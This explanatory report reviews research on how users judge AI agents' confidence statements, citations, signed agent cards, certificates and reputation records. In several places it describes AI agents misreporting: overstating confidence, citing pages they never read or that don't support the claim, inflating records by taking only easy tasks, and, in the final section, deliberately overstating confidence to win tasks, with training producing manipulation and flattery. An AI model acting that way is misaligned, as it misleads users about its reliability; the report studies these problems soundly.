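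The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. In a third version, the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident in one with a long explanation. But long explanations didn't make them better at spotting errors (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Asking an agent to explain its answer may therefore make a user more confident in the answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

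Explanations can mislead people with some training too. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not improve them significantly compared with no explanation.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, readers rated an answer much less likely to be correct when its explanation opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am sure". To simulate a model whose wording follows its internal confidence, the researchers dropped the judgments where the two didn't match, such as when a model sounded sure but its internal probability was low. In the remaining cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which closed between a third and two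 thirds of the gap between them and the model.

A real system would probably do a little worse, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data they used to test them. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than the 0.589 for default wording. Telling a model to sound unsure can also alter its reasoning as well as its tone. In one of the paper's examples, the short "not sure" explanation ends by choosing a different answer. But when the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their default explanations instead, and showed the results to 81 more people, they found similar improvements.

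Matched wording helped participants judge the AI better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing when to step in is useful only to people who can do the task better than the agent or can ask someone who can.

Agents could help people judge their answers by hedging more on the ones they are likely to get wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how far language models do this without prompting. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the discrimination score was only 0.56, so a reader who relied on hedges alone to spot errors would do little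 better than chance.

The models did no better when a question left out information needed to answer it, such as which person or place it was about. Sometimes they replied with a clarifying question, but when they answered instead, they mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption first in only 27 of 471 cases.

### Confidence labels

Developers can also show confidence separately from the text, as a label or a score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the labels are wrong. Their 184 participants first answered each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles.

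For eight puzzles, the confidence label was a good guide, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. For seven puzzles, the label was misleading, with high confidence on wrong advice or low confidence on right advice. Accuracy on these rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. The other five puzzles had medium labels.

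Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles calibrated and the seven miscalibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, because a single answer can't show whether an agent is calibrated. Agent B says "20%" on four tasks that it gets right, and it is still perfectly calibrated. The high and low labels were a good guide in only 8 of 15 cases, so they were almost useless. Participants couldn't have known this at the start, and neither could someone using a new agent. The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, so the puzzles may account for some of the 18-point difference.

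Labels had much weaker effects in a larger experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw an indication of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made a similarly small difference, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62.

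The effect may be weaker partly because these participants only gave ratings. In the puzzle experiment, people had an answer of their own, and a low-confidence label may have been enough reason to keep it.

After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. It may have fallen further in the high-confidence group partly because it had started higher there.

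People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight AI users, some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would mislead a user who thinks "85%" means the answer has been checked.

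Few people seem to ask an AI how confident it is. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same team, this was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A single label can't show that some parts of an answer may be more reliable than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying the uncertainty in the same answers: a score for the whole answer, a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim with a score for each argument, and highlighting of individual words in darker or lighter red. The 192 participants, none of whom had a medical job, saw one of these displays or none while they worked on eight hard medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before they decided.

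The diagram reduced outside checking, although it also made people less sure of their own final answers. Without any display, participants clicked a link on about 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. With the diagram, these figures fell to 32% and 25%. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, even though the red highlights marked reasons for doubt.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge an answer without looking elsewhere. That would save users time but make them depend on the scores. The researchers left the scores much as the model produced them, and they note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. The drop in checking did not measurably reduce accuracy here, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. But the questions were so hard that checking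 may not have helped much. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got only half the questions right.

The displays looked quite different, and the researchers calculated the scores in different ways. Either difference may have mattered more than the level of detail, so it would be wrong to conclude that more detail always reduces checking.

### How tools change an agent's confidence

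These experiments tested how people react to answers to questions, but an agent can look things up and run code before it replies. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that whether this makes the agent's confidence more reliable, as a user might expect, depends on the tool.

Researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The first answered from memory. The second had instructions to use a tool, either a search engine for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train the third to use the tool better. They then averaged each version's stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

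| Question set | Tool | From memory | Told to use the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model expressed more confidence in its wrong answers when it used search, and less when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. An agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

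The benefit of code is only relative, since an average confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still very poor. The harm from search is also hard to judge from the table, which leaves out every question that search helped the model get right. Search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. Since the model was already almost 88% confident in its errors when it answered from memory, the overall gap between its confidence and its accuracy was probably larger before it could search. However, earlier benchmarks that Xuan and colleagues cite found a higher overall calibration error in agents that search than in plain models. Search clearly raised the model's confidence in its remaining errors, which are the cases where a user most needs a warning.

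The researchers then tried to remove this overconfidence through training. One existing method rewards a right answer with 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one with −q², where q is the agent's stated confidence. An agent with a true chance p of being right gets its highest average reward, p², by stating q = p, so the method encourages honesty. But it gives the agent little incentive to get better at hard questions, because raising p from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the average reward. With this method, the small model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

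Xuan and colleagues designed a different reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever confidence the agent states. Raising p from 0 to 0.2 is now worth at least 0.2. With this reward, the calibration error fell only to 0.303, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%, and discrimination improved from 0.600 to 0.699. On factual questions from outside the training set, the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192.

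The models in these tests had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, and they answered short questions with definite answers. Xuan and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models, or for long tasks where success is less clearly defined.

### Tone and the presence of an answer

An agent's manner can make it seem reliable even when it doesn't say how sure it is. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Participants sent it one of several sample questions and got false information back, in either a more or a less conversational style. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

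People trusted the false information more when the assistant's style was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style making people less likely to see the assistant as just a machine that can't make subjective judgments.

The experiment used only false information, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. The style may raise their trust in true and false statements equally. That would matter less with an agent that is nearly always right, and it could even help people who trust such an agent too little.

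Some participants also saw a warning icon, an optional button for checking the information, or a button they had to press before continuing. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. They may already have been more skeptical, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking lowers trust.

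Just having an answer available can also raise people's confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong.

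In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the third experiment, people also reported their confidence in their answers. Access to the AI cut right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Whether people had to ask for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

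Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without access to AI but didn't vary the AI's tone, so they can't say how much of the effect came from fluent wording. The participants' belief in the AI may also have been reasonable. The researchers tried the questions on three much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which often got all but the hardest one right, so people used to such models had reason to expect a correct answer. They may also have taken the fact that the AI answered as a sign that it knew, as people reasonably do when a stranger at a bus stop answers a question.

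Financial stakes made people a little more careful. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In the two later experiments, where participants saw a reminder of the money before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" 7% or 8% of the time, compared with about 40% without AI.

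### Whether agents should express more doubt

If people believe AI answers too readily, agents could express more doubt. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable for people seeking information, who see following wrong advice as worse than ignoring right advice.

But expressing doubt also makes people more likely to reject correct advice. In the puzzle experiment, Fregosi and colleagues looked at participants who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice. Their measure compares how often these people kept the wrong answer with how often they switched to the right one, so a value above 1 means they usually kept it. The value was 0.53 when the advice was labelled high confidence, 1.44 when it was labelled medium and 5.96 when it was labelled low. However, people were least likely to follow wrong advice when the label was medium.

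Warren and colleagues cite an older experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Fregosi and colleagues cite another in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy.

When an agent understates its confidence, the harm to the user depends on her threshold for delegating. Suppose agent A, which is right 80% of the time, said "60%". A user with a threshold of 0.70 would do every task herself and get 60 on average instead of 70. She would also see no results that might change her mind. If agent B lowered its higher figure from "95%" to "75%", the same user would lose nothing, because she would still delegate the same 80 tasks. But if each failure did 100 in damage, her threshold would be 0.85. She would then stop using B, and her average would fall from 76 to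 60. So understating confidence can harm the user even when the stakes are high.

Stating lower figures would be an improvement for an overconfident agent, like the ones Xuan and colleagues tested. If an agent says "95%" on every task but is right on 60%, saying "60%" instead would stop the user from delegating at a loss. This is a reason to make confidence accurate, but it doesn't support cautious wording from an agent whose figures are already right.

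An agent that expresses doubt about everything also fails to tell the user which answers to check. If it began every answer with "I'm not sure", its discrimination score would be 0.5, even if the phrase was honest every time. The improvement that Steyvers and colleagues found came from putting "not sure" on answers with low internal confidence and "sure" on those with high confidence, which let readers tell the two kinds of answer apart.

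Even if an agent hedges selectively, a first-time user who sees it say "95%" can't tell whether it is like agent B or says "95%" about everything. To find out, she would need to see results, either from her own tasks or from somebody else's measurements.

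## Cited sources, identity and certificates

Provenance signals are information about where a claim, a piece of content or an agent comes from, such as a link to a source or a certificate from a testing firm. These signals can be genuine even when the agent's claim is false. They look like better evidence than the agent's own stated confidence because they direct the user to something outside the agent.

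| Signal | What it proves if genuine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A citation for a claim | The page exists and supports the claim | Whether the page is correct and up to date |
| A signed credential on a photo, video or document | The holder of a certain key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene was staged or the document is accurate |
| A signed description or certificate of an agent | The holder of a certain key made these statements about the agent | Whether the statements are true, and whether the agent is right this time |

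Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, describe a real citation for a false claim. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, so the article was out of date. A user who followed the link would probably have been more convinced that the answer was right.

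Some cameras and editing programs attach a digitally signed credential to each photo, recording the device and any edits. If someone later alters the image, the signature no longer matches. But a valid credential doesn't show that the content is true. A camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene, and an agent could attach a valid credential to a chart of invented numbers. Most honest photos carry no credential, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery.

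### Whether citations raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect people who can choose whether to look at them. In March 2024, 303 participants each typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. For some people the addresses were the top search results for the answer. For others, the researchers drew them at random from the results for earlier participants' questions. (Even the relevant pages had played no part in the answers, since the researchers looked for them afterwards.)

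Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and five raised it about as much as one.

Ding and colleagues also say in their abstract that the increase held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the main analysis, answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points above answers with none, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points below those with relevant ones. This puts answers with random citations about 0.13 points above those with none, but Ding and colleagues did not test that difference. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, its standard error is roughly 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

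The study's one direct comparison included only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. But people who check citations are probably more doubtful to begin with, so this comparison is weak evidence about everyone else.

The reported 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations is also puzzling. The two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). When participants checked random citations, they scored the answers about 0.7 points below the average for answers with relevant ones. If they checked a tenth of the answers with random citations, those lower scores account for only about 0.07 points of the gap. Participants who found an irrelevant link might have marked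 down later answers too, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and found no significant one.

Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups of people. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if ten different people had given them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. With that correction, the effect of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random citations would no longer be.

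Nobody looked at about 90% of the citations, and a citation's relevance can't affect someone who hasn't looked at it. If citations raise trust among people who don't look at them, random citations should raise it as much as relevant ones. This argument supports the abstract's claim better than the paper's own numbers do.

The 9.77% figure may be too high because it counts mouse movements. Participants didn't have to open a page to be counted, and some may have moved the mouse over a number by accident. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but the experiment can't show who checked because of existing doubts and who became doubtful by checking.

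### Appeals to authority in real conversations

An answer can also mention a source without giving the user any way to find it, as in "according to official guidance". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens in 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. (Ahana Biswas is not the Biswas of the delegation experiment.) The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations recorded.

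In 368,644 of the exchanges, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. Of the chatbot's answers in these exchanges, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address.

The first figure comes from matching text against a list of phrases, and in a small manual check, only about two thirds of the matches were real appeals to authority. Correcting for this would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with an address. The list may also have missed an unknown number of appeals.

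The second figure describes the saved records, which may lack links that users saw on screen. The ChatGPT and Gemini records had no separate field for sources. Only 0.5% of the records from Perplexity, a search service built around cited answers, contained a written web address. Perplexity's records do have fields for sources, but 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had neither a link nor a saved source. The 1.33% figure therefore can't be used as the rate at which chatbots gave their users a source.

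Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. Both were slightly more common after an appeal to authority than after other answers, and more common still after an answer with a web address. This doesn't show that links cause doubt, because chatbots may give more links on disputed subjects or to people who have already asked for evidence. The records also omit clicks, so a user who checked a link and was satisfied looks the same as one who believed the answer without checking.

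These limits make the study a poor test of whether citations raise trust, and it doesn't contradict the experiment. It does suggest that new users will see many appeals to authority without a source, but people who share conversations publicly may not be typical, and the records end in 2025.

### Whether the cited pages exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often AI systems invent web addresses. They tested links from ten systems released in 2024 and 2025. If a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no archived copy, so the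 pages probably never existed. (The archive misses some real pages, so a few of them may have.)

Longer reports with more links were no more reliable. Google's research agent gave 113 links per question, the most of any system, and 13.3% of them were invented, also the highest share. OpenAI's gave 41, of which 3.5% were invented. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of its links on medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

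Developers can largely fix the problem of dead links by giving models a tool for testing them. When Rao and colleagues did this with three models, dead links fell below 1% of the total. But a working link shows only that a page exists at that address.

### Whether the cited pages support the claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and compared the sentences with the pages they cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A user who clicks a link and glances at the headline would usually be reassured, even in many cases where the page doesn't support the claim.

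Their method was strict. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention the fact, or if the result was uncertain. They applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without one, though the agent may not have meant it to cover them all. Another language model judged the sentences, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. Other work supports their findings, though. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and others in which the cited sources didn't support about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search.

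An unsupported sentence may still be true. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. In about 31% of that agent's errors, its material did not support the sentence. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but the citations were missing, incomplete or based on notes without a source.

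Human judges have also found more problems with sourcing than with facts. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 news answers from four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

An agent's citations can get worse as it does more research. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were still on topic. For these two models, 150 searches would have been a bad sign, even though a user would naturally trust a report more after hearing that the agent had made that many.

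Outright contradictions are much rarer than missing support. In tests by Walters and colleagues, the cited page contradicted the answer in 1.0% to 9.4% of cases, depending on the model. They chose facts that had changed since the models' training, so ordinary questions should produce fewer contradictions. When they asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted them, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. Although opening the link wouldn't have helped with PayPal, it would have exposed most of the outdated answers.

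### Whether the agent used the page it cites

A user may take a link to mean that the agent read the page and based its answer on it. When Walters and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna search the live web, it opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, and answered from the short extracts in the search results. Across the models in their controlled tests, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

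Agents can also answer from memory and cite a source they didn't use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave small open models a question and passages containing the answer, then changed a fact in the passages, such as a date, and asked again. A model that still gave the original fact was relying on memory rather than the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

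The result depends on how far the researchers moved the date. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the change was two to five years and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century. A careful reader would also reject a source that put a modern event in the wrong century, so some of these answers may reflect good judgment.

Larger models can rely on memory too. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers in a test on scientific questions but scored 0.417 out of 1 for how well its cited documents supported them. A system built to correct citations scored 0.758. According to the paper, GPT-5.5 scored lower because it answered mainly from what it had learned in training.

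A page that supports an agent's claim is weaker evidence if the agent settled on the claim first and then looked for a citation than if it started from the page. An agent that works this way will tend to pick a page that agrees with it and may pass over others that don't. A user may not care which came first, as long as the page supports the claim. When an agent adds links to nearly every answer, the presence of a link also doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, just as a stated confidence of "95%" on every task doesn't.

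Exact quotations make checking easier, because a user can search the page for the words. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the share of clinical claims that models backed with a word-for-word quotation from the source. The share was 97.9% for Claude Opus 5, 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and 34.4% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. Even when a quotation is exact, a user still has to judge whether it supports the claim and whether the source is right.

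### How a signed agent description works

Identity signals concern the agent as a whole. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets agents find and message one another. Each agent can publish an "agent card", a short file describing what it is and does. Suppose that Northgate, an invented company, offers an agent that translates contracts. An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation sets out how software checks a signed card, and the whole process goes roughly like this:

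1. Northgate writes a card with the agent's name, version, skills and web address.
2. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text.
3. Northgate has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the text. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the private key.
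4. The user's software downloads the card, sees which key it names and fetches that public key from a published set.
5. The software puts the card into the standard form again and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one letter, the check fails.
6. The software decides whether to accept this signer at all.

The last step requires judgment. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that users need a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. Without such a policy, a valid signature proves only that somebody signed the card.

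The person or company that signs an agent's card may be the agent's own operator. Bernstein's *A2A v1.0* describes a program for coordinating agents in which each installation signs its card with its own key and publishes the public key at the same address as the card. The signature protects the card from tampering by outsiders, but only the operator vouches for its contents. A fraudster could register a web address that resembles Northgate's, write a card and give it an equally valid signature.

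Even a genuine card from Northgate contains only Northgate's description of its own agent. The signature covers the words "version 3.1", but Northgate could replace the underlying model without changing them. A card may not identify a company at all. Specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the name, version and skills as required, but the provider and the signature as optional.

### What an outside certificate adds

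A verifiable credential can carry a third party's claims about a subject. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted the current version of the credential standard in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*, an issuer makes the claims, a holder keeps the credential and a verifier checks it.

Suppose a testing firm has Northgate's agent translate 500 contracts. The firm, as the issuer, signs a credential stating that version 3.1 translated 94% of them correctly. Northgate holds the credential and sends it to a customer, whose software checks the firm's signature and whether the credential has expired or the firm has withdrawn it.

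The customer's software must also check that the sender hasn't copied somebody else's credential. The testing firm makes this possible by including the agent's public key in what it signs. The software can then send a random number and ask the agent to sign it, which only the holder of the matching private key can do. A draft proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, calls this proof "key binding".

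After all these checks, different parties are still vouching for different things:

| What the customer wants to know | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the credential? | The signature check settles this |
| Does the testing firm's key really belong to it? | Whoever runs the directory or web address where the key appears |
| How did the agent do on the 500 contracts? | The testing firm |
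| Is the testing firm competent and honest? | Whoever accredited it, if anyone did |
| Does the running agent still use the model that the firm tested? | Northgate |
| Is the translation of her contract correct? | Nobody |

An early draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) warns that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims" in a credential. The customer must now decide whether to believe the testing firm instead of whether to believe Northgate. That helps if the firm has a track record and no stake in the sale. If she trusts the result, she can use it like a benchmark score, with the same limits.

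### New models under known names

Most people will never look at an agent card, but they recognize company names. When a well-known company releases a model, users may trust it based on how the company's earlier models performed. This is partly reasonable, because the company probably used similar methods and could lose customers if the model performs badly.

But products with the same brand name can differ a lot. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages supported 76.8% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54.2% from its successor, Opus 4.6. Someone who had checked the older model and expected the same from the newer one would have overestimated the share of supported claims by more than 20 percentage points. The share also fell from 58.8% to 47.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 51.8% to 58.7% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The newer models may well have been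 better at other things.

Two products built on the same model can differ in reliability. Rao and colleagues found that 4.8% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented addresses when it used ordinary search, compared with 13.3% when it ran as a research agent. When a small company advertises that its agent runs on a famous model, that model's reputation comes from its use with different instructions and tools.

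### Why newcomers start with distrust

An unknown agent is in a similar position to a newcomer in an online community where anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick used game theory to show that people in such communities have reason to treat newcomers worse than established members. Newcomers have to "pay their dues" before they get full cooperation.

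If an agent's seller charges 10 per job and spends 6 on doing it properly, it earns 4. A dishonest seller takes the 10, does nothing and loses its reputation. If it can return the next day under a new name and charge 10 again, it earns 10 per job, which is more than the honest seller earns.

Now suppose customers pay an unknown seller only 4 for its first job and 10 for each job after that. A seller that cheats every time under a new name earns 4 per job, the same as an honest seller in the long run. Building a good reputation before cheating earns it no more, because the 6 it saves by cheating equals the 6 it loses on the first job under its next name. If the first payment is below 4, an honest seller earns more.

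Honest newcomers lose 2 on their first job because customers can't distinguish them from cheats who have come back under new names. Friedman and Resnick show that as long as names are free, no other arrangement leads to substantially more cooperation. A user who distrusts an unknown agent may therefore be acting sensibly even if most unknown agents are good.

The dues can be restrictions instead of money. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with little reputation work under strict limits, such as a cap on transaction value and compulsory oversight. These limits would protect the first customers and also discourage taking a new name, since whoever took one would have to start again with small jobs.

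Friedman and Resnick considered two other solutions. One is an entry fee, which keeps out some honest people who can't afford it. The other is a free name that nobody can replace, because an intermediary gives each person only one. For agents, the closest equivalent would be to attach the record to the company behind the agent, using a key that customers can link to a registered business. A fraudster could still register another business, but that takes more effort than renaming an agent.

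### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

A newcomer might reduce this distrust by getting a certificate. Whether the certificate should reassure anyone depends on who applies and how hard it is to get. Well-known companies already have customers, so they gain little from a certificate. Dubious companies have more to gain, so they may be the most eager to apply if the requirements are easy to meet.

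In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared lists of certified websites with the results of automated safety tests. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A difference remained among complex commercial sites, so the result wasn't only due to simple, harmless sites having no use for a seal. A competing seal from the Better Business Bureau had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with it appeared modestly more likely to be trustworthy.

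The same could happen with agents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are untrustworthy, and 10 of those 50 get a seal, as do 95 of the 950 good ones. Then 10 of the 105 agents with a seal are untrustworthy, or 9.5%, compared with about 4.5% of those without one. A user who chose an agent with a seal over one without would roughly double her risk, even though every seal was genuine.

Edelman studied lax certification of websites in the 2000s, so the results may not apply to a demanding test. A seal is good evidence when it is harder for bad agents to get than for good ones. Before relying on a seal, a user would want to know what an agent had to do to earn it and how many applicants failed.

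### Records built on easy tasks

Certificates of past performance can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues describe a tamper-proof public ledger that would record the outcome of every job an agent does. They warn that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose agent C succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while agent D does better on both, at 99% and 80%. If C accepts 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, its overall success rate is about 96%. If D accepts 50 of each, its rate is 89.5%. A user with a hard task who picks the agent with the higher overall rate will choose C, even though D is more likely to succeed. With the threshold of 0.70 from the earlier example, she should delegate to D, or do the task herself if only C is available.

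The record contains no false entries, so signatures and tamper-proof storage don't help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, issued by other agents, for particular kinds of work such as translating legal documents. C could then no longer use easy tasks to hide its weakness at hard ones. But it could still choose the simplest contracts within that category. And if one company owned both C and the agents issuing its credentials, those agents might praise C whatever it did. A user would also need to know which jobs C had turned down, and a record of completed work leaves those out.

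## Why an agent may gain by overstating its confidence

An agent can improve its record without falsifying any entries by accepting only easy jobs. Overstating its confidence is even easier, because it only has to report a higher number. Whether this benefits the agent depends on what it gains when the user believes it and what it loses when it turns out to be wrong.

### Manipulation, error and habit

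Manipulation of a signal means sending a signal that departs from the agent's own information because of how the user will respond to it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task and says "90%". It could have got there in several ways:

- Honest error: its internal estimate is 90%, and it reports that estimate.
- Habit: its internal estimate is 60%, but training rewarded confident wording, so it writes "90%" whatever depends on the answer.
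- Manipulation: its internal estimate is 60%, and it writes "90%" because a higher figure gets it the task.

The user sees the same figure whether the agent overstates its confidence through honest error, habit or manipulation, but improving the agent's estimates would correct only the honest error. To tell habit from manipulation, a researcher can change what the agent gains from delegation and see whether its report changes while its estimate stays the same. This test doesn't depend on whether the agent has intentions in any deeper sense.

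Steyvers and colleagues found a gap between models' internal probabilities and their default wording. The gap looks like habit, since nothing in that experiment rewarded the models for being believed. But training can make such a habit hard to distinguish from a strategy for being believed. Arghal and colleagues point out that developers commonly tune models on human feedback, and they cite studies in which this led to manipulation and flattery. If raters prefer confident answers, training favors confident wording because of its effect on people, even if the finished model never adjusts its wording to a particular user.

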